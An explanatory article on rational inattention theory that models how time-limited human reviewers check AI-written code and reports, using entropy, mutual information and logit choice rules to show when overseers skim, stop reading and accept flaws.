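# Rational inattention and how people with limited attention use AI advice

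## Decisions, signals and the measurement of information

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people make decisions when they have more information than they can take in. It began with the economist Christopher Sims's work in the early 2000s. The theory assumes that learning takes attention, and that people choose what to learn and how precisely. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews applications to firms that are slow to adjust their prices, investors who hold too narrow a range of assets, and voters who know little about the politicians they elect. More recently, researchers have applied the theory to people who take advice from AI systems and may check it before they act.

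### Accepting or rejecting a piece of AI work

Suppose an AI coding agent has written a change to a company's payment software. The change is eight hundred lines long and comes with a fluent description and passing tests. An engineer has five minutes to accept or reject it, which is not enough time to read every line. The change may contain a flaw that would charge some customers twice.

Software teams now routinely face decisions of this kind. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners experienced in code review. They note that AI tools make code easier to produce but not necessarily easier to review. A change can look plausible, with a polished description and generated tests, and still leave the reviewer unsure how it will handle unusual inputs or how easy it will be to maintain. It is harder to say how much checking happens in practice.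 In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Among the agent-written changes that projects adopted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026, which is roughly the rate for human-written changes. However, another study they cite found the opposite trend, with reviewers approving more and commenting less over time, and some of their own results change direction under other defensible ways of counting. A record that somebody reviewed a change also doesn't show how much that person took in.

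The engineer is a *reader*, a person who receives advice and then decides. A reader who decides whether to accept an AI's work is an *overseer*. The *adviser* is whoever chooses what information the reader sees, here the AI agent, because it wrote the description as well as the code. The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision and that the reader does not know. Here it has two values, sound and flawed. The overseer has two *options*, accept and reject, and the *payoff* is what an option yields in a given state. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a right decision (accepting sound work or rejecting flawed work) has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0. Real payoffs are less even, because charging customers twice does more harm than a day's delay. Real reviewers also have more options. Rahman and colleagues' respondents described postponing a change or passing it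 to somebody else.

Before reading anything, the overseer has some idea of how likely a flaw is. This is the *prior*, a probability for each state. A *signal* is anything whose value depends at least partly on the state, such as a line that looks wrong or a general impression after a skim. After taking in a signal the overseer holds revised probabilities, the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule gives the revision:

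$$P(\text{flawed} \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the signal and $P(s)$ is its overall probability across both states. Suppose a quick check gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the work is sound or flawed. If the overseer starts at even odds, a verdict of "flawed" raises the probability of a flaw to 90%. If only one change in ten has a flaw, the same verdict raises it to just 50%, because out of a hundred changes the check will flag nine of the ten flawed ones and, by mistake, nine of the ninety sound ones.

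### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much a reader has learned, one needs a measure of how uncertain the reader was to begin with. The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories who was working on telegraphs and telephones. In the book Shannon and Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, made out of Shannon's paper and an essay by Warren Weaver, Shannon asks what properties a measure of uncertainty should have. It should change smoothly with the probabilities. Among equally likely possibilities, it should grow with their number. And if someone breaks one choice into two successive choices, the total should stay the same, with the second choice weighted by the probability of reaching it. Only one formula satisfies all of this, up to the choice of unit, and Shannon called it *entropy*:

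$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Shannon put little weight on the derivation and thought that the formula's real justification was its uses. Entropy is zero when one state is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*. Two equally likely states have an entropy of one bit, and sixteen have four. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Economists often work in nats because the algebra is simpler.

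*Mutual information* is the amount by which a reader can expect entropy to fall on seeing a signal. For a state $X$ and a signal $S$,

$$I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S) = \sum_{x,s} p(x,s)\log\frac{p(x,s)}{p(x)\,p(s)}$$

where $H(X \mid S)$ is the entropy that remains after the signal, averaged over the signals that might arrive. The second form makes clear that mutual information measures statistical dependence. If state and signal are independent, then $p(x,s)$ equals $p(x)p(s)$, every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

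At even odds, the overseer starts with one bit of uncertainty. A signal that is right 75% of the time leaves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, whichever state it indicates. The entropy of that posterior is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits, so the signal carried about 0.19 bits. For a signal that is right 90% of the time, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits and the information is 0.53 bits. Roughan (2013) shows in *Information Theory* that a two-valued signal with error rate α carries at most 1 − H(α) bits, and that it reaches this maximum when the two states are equally likely. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's (2003) textbook example is a faulty disk drive that flips one stored digit in ten, the same error rate as the overseer's 90% signal.

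| How often the signal is right | Entropy left (bits) | Information carried (bits) | Information carried (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Information does not rise in proportion to accuracy. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% takes 0.19 bits, and raising it from 75% to 90% takes another 0.34. An example from Shannon and Weaver helps to explain why. A line sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. It conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the line delivered pure noise, half the digits would still be right by luck, but it would convey no information. An overseer who tosses a coin likewise gets half the verdicts right without any information about the work.

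How much uncertainty a check removes also depends on the prior. When only one change in ten has a flaw, the overseer starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the check that is right 90% of the time removes only 0.21 bits.

### Long texts and small amounts of information

The length of a text is therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries about the state. In Weaver's example, a sender has only two possible messages, the whole of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". If the two are equally likely, the choice between them amounts to one bit, even though one is far longer. Information in this sense is a property of the whole set of possible messages and their probabilities, and Shannon and Weaver warn readers not to confuse it with meaning.

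For example, suppose the AI agent writes a confident, well-organised description of its own work for 95% of its sound changes and 90% of its flawed ones. An overseer who starts at even odds and reads such a description should then put the probability that the work is sound at 51%. Treated as a signal with two values, confident or not, the description carries about 0.007 bits of information about whether the work is sound. Three more pages would add nothing to this unless they tended to differ between sound and flawed work. Those pages may still hold a good deal of information about other things, such as how the new code is organised, which would give an overseer who must later maintain the code a reason to read them. For the decision to accept or reject the work, no text can supply more information than the overseer's initial uncertainty, which is one bit at even odds.

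Mutual information measures how much uncertainty is removed, not how much work it takes to remove it. An expert might spend a whole afternoon finding a flaw and gain at most one bit about whether to accept, so mutual information may be a poor measure of the effort of reading. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend it as a benchmark for situations in which people can get information in whatever form suits them, for instance by asking an expert any question they choose. They accept that it fits badly when someone has to count the balls on a screen one at a time to learn which colour is more common. Searching eight hundred lines of code for a bug is more like counting balls. The measure would be closer to the real effort if a colleague could simply tell the overseer which function to look at.

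### Information available and information absorbed

So far "signal" could have meant either what is on the page or what the reader takes in. The whole theory starts from the difference between them. Herbert Simon described it in his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon wrote that information consumes the attention of its recipients, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time, and reported that the answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel.

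Simon concluded from this that a computer or a new department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes over more information from others than it gives out. By this rule, an AI agent that produces eight hundred lines and a long description in a few minutes may save its users a lot of work and still add to the load on whoever has to approve the result.

In rational inattention, the signal that counts is the one the reader absorbs. If the flaw is visible in the code, the whole text settles the state and provides the full bit, but an overseer who skims might absorb only 0.19 bits. An overseer can never absorb more about the state than the text contains, but can absorb any smaller amount, and adding material does not by itself close the gap. Weaver suspected that it could widen the gap. By analogy with an overloaded telephone line, he guessed that exceeding "the capacity of the audience"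 wastes the surplus and also causes error and confusion throughout. He offered no evidence for this.

### Gross and net payoff

There are two ways to judge how well the overseer has done. The *gross payoff* is the expected quality of the final decision. The *net payoff* is the gross payoff minus the cost of the attention used to reach that decision.

Suppose each bit of attention reduces the overseer's payoff by half a unit. The overseer can decide without reading the change, skim it and be right 75% of the time, or read it closely and be right 90% of the time. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the gross payoff equals the chance of being right, which is 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90. After the reduction for attention, the net payoffs are 0.50, 0.66 and 0.63, so an overseer who cares about the net payoff will skim. The company would prefer close reading if it looks only at which changes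 turned out to be faulty.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, judge AI advice by the gross payoff because people often evaluate the quality of a decision separately from the effort behind it, which the decision maker bears privately and others can hardly observe. Gross and net payoffs can move in opposite directions. In one of their numerical examples, a person must decide whether to treat a patient and can gather more information after receiving advice from an AI. The advice raises the net payoff from 0.12 to 0.30 but lowers the gross payoff from 0.36 to 0.30, because the person stops investigating once the advice arrives.

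The gross payoff is not always the right measure for an institution. A company pays for its engineers' time, and the hours they spend on one change take time away from the others in the queue, so it has reason to count part of the cost of their attention. But customers who are charged twice because of a faulty change have no reason to count that cost.

### Three views of limited attention

Researchers disagree about what limits a reader's attention and how well the reader uses it. Some, following Sims's first model, assume a fixed capacity: a reader can process only so many bits and uses them on the questions where they are most valuable. Others assume no fixed limit, and expect the reader to continue until the effort of taking in a little more information would outweigh its benefit to the decision. Still others doubt that readers allocate attention optimally, and explain their attention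 by habit, rules of thumb and whatever stands out on the page.

Maćkowiak and colleagues, who support rational inattention, conjecture that the theory best describes decisions people make repeatedly, and concede that it fits new, quick, one-off decisions less clearly. The engineer with five minutes falls somewhere in between, with hundreds of past reviews to learn from but no experience of this particular change.

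## The fixed-capacity view: a reader with a limited number of bits

Christopher Sims came to rational inattention through the macroeconomic puzzle of why people and firms respond slowly to economic news, even when they could look it up for free. Economists had explained the delay by the cost of changing prices, other adjustment costs, or lags in the arrival of information. Sims argued in papers from 1998 and 2003 that these explanations fit the data only with elaborate assumptions. *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda* (Sims, 2006) restates the argument. Responses to economy-wide events are slow and smooth, but each person's behaviour also has its own erratic component. A single limit on how much information a person can process would produce both.

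The idea also fits ordinary experience. Matějka and Sims (2011) point out in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems* that on most days most of us do not look up interest rates and adjust our bank balances to match, although anyone with an internet connection could easily do so.

### The reader as a channel

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) proposes that what a person observes can affect their actions only through a communication channel of finite capacity. In Shannon's theory, a channel consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, and the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the largest mutual information it allows between input and output. In Sims's model, the inputs are facts about the world and the outputs are the person's actions.

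Shannon had proved that, with suitable coding, any kind of message can travel at a rate close to capacity, whether the channel is a wire, a radio link or a messenger. Sims could therefore leave aside how the brain works. His model limits how many bits get through, and the person chooses which ones.

Write $X$ for the state, $A$ for the reader's action, $u$ for the payoff and $C$ for the capacity. The reader's problem is

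$$\max_{p(a\mid x)} \; E[u(A,X)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X;A)\le C$$

The reader chooses the probability of each action in each state, while the prior over states is fixed. The formula no longer includes the signal because each signal can stand for one action. As Maćkowiak and colleagues explain, telling apart two signals that lead to the same action would waste capacity.

Capacity is a rate, so a reader's limit for one decision is that rate multiplied by the time available. If the engineer can process only 0.19 bits about the code in five minutes, then starting from even odds, no way of reading it in that time can beat the 75% accuracy of a skim.

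A reader with finite capacity also cannot respond exactly to a continuous quantity, because a number with unlimited digits can carry unlimited information. Sims's 2006 paper concludes that people will act as if they saw the economy with some error, even if an authority announces its state exactly. By the same reasoning, when an AI's report gives a correct and precise figure, the reader's response to it will still be somewhat noisy.

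### Why the best signal is the truth plus normal noise

The problem has a simple solution when the reader must estimate a quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) prior and loses the square of the error. Let the prior variance be $\sigma^2$. The best estimate is the posterior mean, and the expected loss is the variance that remains after reading, $v$. A normal distribution has entropy $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so a reader who goes from variance $\sigma^2$ to variance $v$ has processed

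$$I=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\ \text{bits}, \qquad\text{and with } I=C,\quad v=\sigma^2\,2^{-2C}$$

Each extra bit cuts the remaining variance to a quarter and so halves the typical error.

This assumes that the remaining uncertainty is also normal. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so a reader who wants to reduce the error variance to $v$ removes the least entropy, and uses the fewest bits, by leaving normally distributed errors. A signal equal to the truth plus independent normal noise achieves this if the noise has variance $\sigma^2/(2^{2C}-1)$.

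The reader then moves a fraction $1-2^{-2C}$ of the way from the prior mean to the signal, which is three quarters for one bit. Suppose a cost turns out $4,000 higher than the reader expected. With one bit, the reader's estimate rises by $3,000 on average, with some random error. If the reader takes in another bit about the same cost on each following day, the estimate will have risen on average by 94% of the $4,000 on the second day and 98% on the third. Sims set out to explain this kind of slow, noisy adjustment.

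The fraction depends on capacity alone. Luo and Young (2014) point out in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention* that when a quantity becomes more volatile, a reader with fixed capacity who tracks only that quantity gives new information the same weight as before, but makes bigger errors.

Matějka and Sims prove that if the quantity is known to lie within a bounded range, then under broad conditions the reader's best strategy uses only a finite number of responses, even though the quantity varies continuously. In a numerical example in Sims's 2006 paper, a person with uncertain wealth between 0 and 1 decides how much to spend now and how much to save. The person would always spend half with full information, but with limited information spends exactly 0.4 in 72% of cases. An overseer who scores AI answers from 0 to 100 might likewise use only a few of those scores.

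### Dividing attention between two items

Suppose an AI system prepares a long budget report from which a manager must estimate two independent costs, materials and shipping. In thousands of dollars, the manager's prior variance is 16 for materials and 1 for shipping, so typical errors would be $4,000 and $1,000. The report contains enough to work out both costs exactly. Mistakes about either cost matter equally, and the manager wants the smallest total squared error:

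$$\min_{C_m,\,C_s\ge 0}\; 16\cdot 2^{-2C_m}+1\cdot 2^{-2C_s}\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_m+C_s\le C$$

A little extra attention to either cost reduces the loss in proportion to that cost's remaining variance, so the manager should always attend to the more uncertain cost. The first two bits should all go to materials, which brings its variance down from 16 to 1. The manager should then split any further bits equally between materials and shipping.

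| Capacity (bits) | Bits on materials | Bits on shipping | Error variance, materials | Error variance, shipping | Value of a further bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The last column shows how fast the total squared error falls as capacity rises. With three bits the total error is 1, compared with 2.125 if the bits were split evenly, at 1.5 each, and 1.25 if all three were used on materials.

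Matějka (2018), in *Introduction to Rational Inattention*, gives a formula for the split. Materials receive $\tfrac12 C+\tfrac14\log_2 16$ bits, as long as the ratio of the two variances is no greater than $2^{2C}$. If capacity is too low to meet this condition, the formula would give shipping a negative amount of attention. Fulton (2017), in *Mechanics of linear quadratic Gaussian rational inattention tracking problems*, solves the problem for any number of items, including correlated ones, and explains that negative attention would mean forgetting something the manager already knew about shipping in order to learn more about materials. The model doesn't allow this, so shipping receives zero attention.

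The best use of three bits also depends on what the estimates are for. If the manager needs only the total budget, the best signal is a noisy reading of the total, whose prior variance is 17. Three bits reduce that variance to about 0.27, whereas adding the two separate estimates would leave an error variance of 1. The manager would know the total fairly well without knowing as much about either cost.

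### What the model predicts about reading AI output

On this view, a reader attends to what is both uncertain and consequential. Fulton shows that in problems like the manager's, an item's rank for attention depends on its prior variance multiplied by the weight on errors about it. An item that ranks low enough gets no attention, even if the report states it clearly and correctly. If an AI agent added a careful paragraph on shipping, a manager with two bits would still rely on their prior about shipping.

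Readers divide their attention according to how uncertain they believe each quantity is. Suppose shipping costs actually vary as much as materials do, but the manager wrongly believes their variance is 1. With two bits, the manager will ignore shipping, leaving an error variance of 16 in the estimate of shipping costs. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that wrong priors can do more damage under rational inattention because they distort what people attend to as well as what they conclude. An overseer with misplaced confidence in one part of an AI's work is therefore unlikely to discover the mistake by reading.

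Higher stakes can change how a manager divides attention, but not the total amount. Suppose errors about shipping become sixteen times as costly. Uncertainty about the two costs now matters equally, so a manager with three bits gives each cost 1.5. The error variance for shipping falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but for materials it rises from 0.5 to 2. If errors about both costs become sixteen times as costly, the manager divides the bits as before. On this view, a company that tells its engineers to watch above all for double charging should expect them to miss more of everything else. It should expect no change if it tells them that every kind of flaw matters more.

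Sims also considered what happens when many people rely on the same short text. The US Federal Reserve then explained its interest-rate decisions in a brief paragraph, and markets often reacted strongly to small changes of wording. Sims did not expect a longer report to make this worse. Readers would still want a short summary, but they would get it from many different sources, whose errors might partly cancel out. A team that relies on one AI-written summary is more like the markets reading that single paragraph, because its members all share the summary's mistakes. A longer document does no harm in this model, because ignoring parts of it uses no capacity. Full disclosure is therefore best when capacity is the reader's only limit and adviser and reader have the same aims.

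These predictions are about reading, but oversight often also involves investigation. Sims separates the use of freely available information from costly investigation. If the odds are even beforehand, a drug company's chief executive gets one bit from a clinical trial and one bit from stepping outside to see whether it is raining, though the trial costs far more. Sims thought it unhelpful to treat such bits as drawing on a limited capacity. Similarly, an overseer who commissions an independent test of an AI's code pays for the test, and can easily absorb the one bit in its verdict.

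### Capacity and the price of attention

The last column of the table above is the *shadow price* of capacity, which is how much the decision would improve, per bit, if the reader had slightly more capacity. Economists write it λ, the same symbol they use for the price of attention, because the two are closely linked. If the manager with three bits had no limit but lost 0.69 units of payoff for each bit processed, the manager would still choose to process three bits and would divide them in the same way. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the two problems as dual in a one-off decision. Someone who saw only this decision could not tell whether the manager faced a fixed capacity or a fixed price.

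The difference appears when circumstances change. With a fixed capacity, the shadow price adjusts and the total attention stays the same. With a fixed price, the total adjusts. Applying Fulton's solution to the manager's problem gives these allocations:

| Circumstances | Fixed capacity of 3 bits (materials, shipping) | Fixed price of 0.69 per bit (materials, shipping) |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 2.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5 |
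| Errors about shipping cost 16 times as much | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| All errors cost 16 times as much | 2.5, 0.5 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| Prior variance of materials falls from 16 to 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The difference in the last row affects how much an overseer gains from help. Suppose an automated check settles most of the uncertainty about materials before the manager starts to read. A manager with a fixed capacity uses the saved attention on shipping and estimates it better than before. A manager who faces a fixed price per bit still gives shipping half a bit and finishes early.

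The choice of model matters in some analyses of financial markets. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe work by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque in which trouble in one market spreads to a healthy one because investors shift their attention to the market in distress. This result depends on investors having a fixed amount of attention. If they could increase their total attention, with each extra unit taking the same effort, the two markets would be independent.

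A fixed-capacity reader also always reads something as long as some item matters and is uncertain, because unused capacity has no value in the model. Matějka and Sims show that if there is instead a penalty on each bit of information, and it is large enough relative to the prior variance, the reader does best to collect no information and act on the prior.

### Whether people can try harder

People can concentrate harder, or read for longer, when a decision matters more, and a fixed capacity doesn't allow for this. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people in the laboratory adjust their attention to incentives. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider it more realistic to let people choose their total attention, and most recent work does so. Sims also moved partway in this direction. *Rational inattention and monetary economics* (Sims, 2010) still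 starts from finite capacity but, according to Luo and Young, also accepts a constant cost per bit as a reasonable alternative.

A defender of fixed capacity can reply that the limit applies to a person's whole life, not to a single task. Sims describes capacity as one pool that a person divides among many uncertainties, so trying harder at one task leaves less for the others. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes the cost of a manager's attention in this way, as its value in other tasks. If each task is a small part of the whole, attention to that task will seem to have a roughly constant cost per unit. This reply keeps the fixed limit for the person as a whole but mostly concedes the objection for any single decision.

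A fixed limit is more plausible when the reader has a deadline. The engineer with five minutes cannot take longer, and neither can someone who has to clear twenty AI-written changes before a release. In the second case the limit covers the whole batch, so reading one change more closely means reading the rest less closely. But a deadline fixes only the time, and an alert engineer may take in more bits in five minutes than a tired one. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that fatigue could make each further bit take more effort than the last. For a reader near a deadline, the effort per bit may likewise start low and then rise steeply. A fixed capacity is the extreme case, in which it rises all at once.

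## The priced-attention view: a reader who decides how much to read

An engineer with no deadline has to decide when to stop reading. In the priced-attention model, each unit of information the engineer takes in lowers the payoff by λ. Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, prefers this model to a fixed limit on attention for any single task, because people can shift attention from other tasks.

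The attention cost in this model is λ times mutual information, which economists call the *Shannon cost*. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify it by imagining a reader who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each requiring the same amount of attention. The expected number of questions is then proportional to the fall in entropy, though strictly only as an average over many decisions. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, derives this result from a theorem about long runs of similar decisions whose information the reader can encode together. In the accept-or-reject case solved below, the reader takes in about a fortieth of a bit per decision, but someone reviewing a single piece of code can't ask a fraction of a question. The Shannon cost therefore suits someone who reviews hundreds of similar changes better than someone who reviews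 one.

### The weighted logit rule

Matějka and McKay work out how such a reader chooses among a few separate options. As with a fixed capacity, the reader needs only one signal for each option they use, and so ends with one posterior for each. What remains is to choose $P(a\mid x)$, the probability of taking option $a$ in state $x$:

$$\max_{P(a\mid x)}\;\sum_x \mu(x)\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,u(a,x)\;-\;\lambda\sum_x\mu(x)\sum_a P(a\mid x)\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)}$$

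Here $\mu(x)$ is the prior and $P(a)=\sum_x\mu(x)P(a\mid x)$ is how often the reader takes option $a$ overall. The first sum is the gross payoff and the second is mutual information.

Suppose the reader becomes slightly more likely to take option $a$ in state $x$. For each unit of added probability in that state, the payoff rises by $u(a,x)$ and the attention cost rises by $\lambda\log[P(a\mid x)/P(a)]$. At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every option the reader uses in that state. Otherwise the reader could gain by moving probability from one option to another. Call the common value $\rho(x)$:

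$$u(a,x)-\lambda\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a)}=\rho(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(a\mid x)=P(a)\,e^{[u(a,x)-\rho(x)]/\lambda}$$

In each state the probabilities of the options must add up to one, and this determines $\rho(x)$. Substituting it gives Matějka and McKay's rule:

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{u(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,x)/\lambda}}$$

A rule like this, in which better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen, is called a *logit*. Economists commonly use logits to describe how consumers choose between products. The ordinary version has no weights $P(a)$, and Matějka and McKay derive it for the case where the reader cannot tell the options apart beforehand.

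The weighted rule is easiest to read as odds. In state $x$, the odds of taking $a$ rather than $b$ are

$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\times e^{[u(a,x)-u(b,x)]/\lambda}$$

The first factor is how much more often the reader takes $a$ overall. The second depends on how much better $a$ is in this state, measured in units of λ. As λ approaches zero, the reader always picks the best option for the state. As λ grows, the second factor approaches one, and the reader relies on whatever looked best before reading.

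### Options the reader never considers

The weights are part of the reader's strategy, so the rule alone doesn't settle what the reader will do. Dean points out that always taking the same option satisfies it, however bad the option. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supply the missing condition. Together with the logit rule, it is necessary and sufficient for an optimum. For every option $a$,

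$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{e^{u(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,x)/\lambda}}\;\le\;1,\quad\text{with equality if } P(a)>0$$

Options with $P(a)>0$ are *active*. The reader never considers the others.

Each fraction compares how well option $a$ does in a state with how well the reader's current mix of options does there, both on an exponential scale. The reader would gain by starting to use option $a$ exactly when the average of these fractions is above one. Engh (2026), in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets*, similarly interprets the condition as the gain from moving a little probability to that option. Engh also extends both results to continuous choices, such as a score anywhere between 0 and 100. The weights usually have no simple formula, though small problems are easy to solve.

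In one of Dean's examples, exactly one of several candidates is right. Suppose an AI agent lists five possible causes of a software fault, and an engineer initially gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Picking the true cause is worth 1 and picking any other is worth 0. If λ is 1 per nat, Dean's solution implies that the engineer will choose between the top two and never consider the other three, even though there is a 30% chance that one of those three is the true cause. If λ were half as large, the engineer would consider the top four. When λ is 1, the engineer picks the first cause 65% of the time and the second 35%. Whichever of the two the engineer picks, it is right 51% of the time.

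An option can be inactive, meaning it is never chosen, without looking bad. Matějka and McKay describe a traveller who can take a train of known, middling speed or one of two buses, each equally likely to be fast or slow. All three have the same expected payoff beforehand. But if one bus tends to be fast when the other is slow, the traveller may devote all their attention to finding the faster bus and never take the train, even though both buses are sometimes slow.

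Adding an option can also lead a reader to choose an existing one they had ignored. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, a reader is nearly sure of the state and takes a safe option without reading. Adding a gamble that wins a large amount in one state and loses as much in the other gives the reader a reason to find out the state. The reader then sometimes takes a third option that was already available. In the ordinary logit model, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Similarly, an overseer who gains the power to release a change to every customer at once might start reading, and so reject changes they would previously have accepted unread.

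### The accept-or-reject case, solved

If an overseer must accept or reject an AI agent's code, the payoffs in the model should reflect how much more harm a bad change does than a delay. Suppose the payoff is 1 for accepting sound work, −9 for accepting flawed work, and 0 for rejecting either. Suppose also that one change in twenty is flawed and that λ is 5 per nat, or about 3.5 per bit.

Without reading, the overseer should accept, because the expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. Rejecting unread would be better only if more than 10% of changes had flaws. Knowing for certain whether each change was flawed would raise the gross payoff to 0.95, but removing all 0.199 nats of initial uncertainty would cost 0.99. The net payoff would be lower than that of rejecting everything unread, so the best strategy must be to read only a little.

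Let $p$ be the overall probability of accepting. If both options are active, each satisfies the condition above with equality:

$$\text{accept:}\quad\frac{0.95\,e^{0.2}}{1+p(e^{0.2}-1)}+\frac{0.05\,e^{-1.8}}{1-p(1-e^{-1.8})}=1$$

$$\text{reject:}\quad\frac{0.95}{1+p(e^{0.2}-1)}+\frac{0.05}{1-p(1-e^{-1.8})}=1$$

The exponents are the payoffs 1 and −9 divided by 5. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving for $p$ gives

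$$p=\frac{0.95}{1-e^{-1.8}}-\frac{0.05}{e^{0.2}-1}\approx 1.138-0.226=0.912$$

The overall odds of accepting are therefore about 10.4 to 1. For sound work, the logit rule multiplies these odds by $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, which gives 12.7 to 1. For flawed work, it multiplies them by $e^{-1.8}$, or 0.165, which gives 1.7 to 1. The overseer accepts about 93% of sound changes and 63% of flawed ones.

Even an overseer who uses their attention as well as possible lets through nearly two thirds of the flaws. Reading raises the gross payoff from 0.50 to 0.60, but subtracting 0.08 for the attention used leaves a net payoff of only 0.52. The overseer puts the probability of a flaw at 3.5% for changes they accept and 21% for changes they reject, so most of the changes they reject are sound.

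If λ is 10, the overseer accepts everything unread. We can confirm this by setting $p=1$ and checking whether rejecting would be worth adding. The left side of the condition for rejecting is $0.95\,e^{-0.1}+0.05\,e^{0.9}$, or about 0.98. This is below one, so the overseer never rejects. When one change in twenty is flawed, the overseer stops reading once λ exceeds about 7.3.

| Price per nat (λ) | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Flaw rates at which the overseer reads |
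|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.1% | 0.01% to 63% |
| 2.5 | 91% | 16% | 0.9% to 34% |
| 5 | 93% | 63% | 3.5% to 21% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 6.1% to 15% |

The middle columns are for a flaw rate of 5%. The table also covers changes in the stakes, because the rule depends only on payoffs divided by λ. Doubling both the gain from sound work and the loss from flawed work has the same effect as halving λ from 5 to 2.5, which cuts the share of flaws the overseer accepts from 63% to 16%. If the overseer had a fixed capacity instead, doubling all the stakes would not change their choices.

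### A more reliable AI and unread acceptance

Suppose λ stays at 5 while the AI improves. Dean shows that the reader's posteriors don't change as the prior moves, provided the prior stays between them. Here the overseer still reads in a way that leads to a posterior flaw probability of either 3.5% or 21%, and only how often each occurs changes. If the flaw rate is below 3.5% before reading, no amount of reading is worth the effort and the overseer accepts everything. If it is above 21%, the overseer rejects everything unread.

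| Flaw rate of the AI | Information read (nats) | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Accepted flaws, share of all cases | Gross payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 15% | 0.033 | 39% | 8% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.039 | 67% | 22% | 2.2% | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 93% | 63% | 3.2% | 0.60 |
| 3.4% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.4% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.90 |

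When the AI's flaw rate falls from 5% to 3.4%, the share of cases in which the overseer accepts a flaw rises slightly, from 3.2% to 3.4%. The rise is larger if the flaw rate starts at 10%, where the overseer accepts a flaw in only 2.2% of cases. An AI with a 2.2% flaw rate leads to just as many accepted flaws, because the overseer doesn't read its changes but does read those of the AI with a 10% flaw rate. Further improvements in the AI reduce the number of accepted flaws only after the overseer has stopped reading.

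The overseer has made no mistake here. The gross payoff rises at every step, mainly because the overseer rejects sound work less often. But a customer who suffers from flaws and gains nothing from quicker approval is worse off when the AI's flaw rate falls from 5% to 3.4%.

Other models of checking that don't use entropy lead to similar conclusions. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), a full check settles whether a result is right but lowers the reader's payoff by a fixed amount. Readers ignore the least reliable sources, check those in the middle and trust the most reliable without checking. With the overseer's payoffs and a reduction of 0.3 per check, the overseer switches from checking everything to checking nothing when the flaw rate falls below 3.3%. Accepted flaws then jump from zero to 3.3% of cases, which is a sharper version of the effect in the table.

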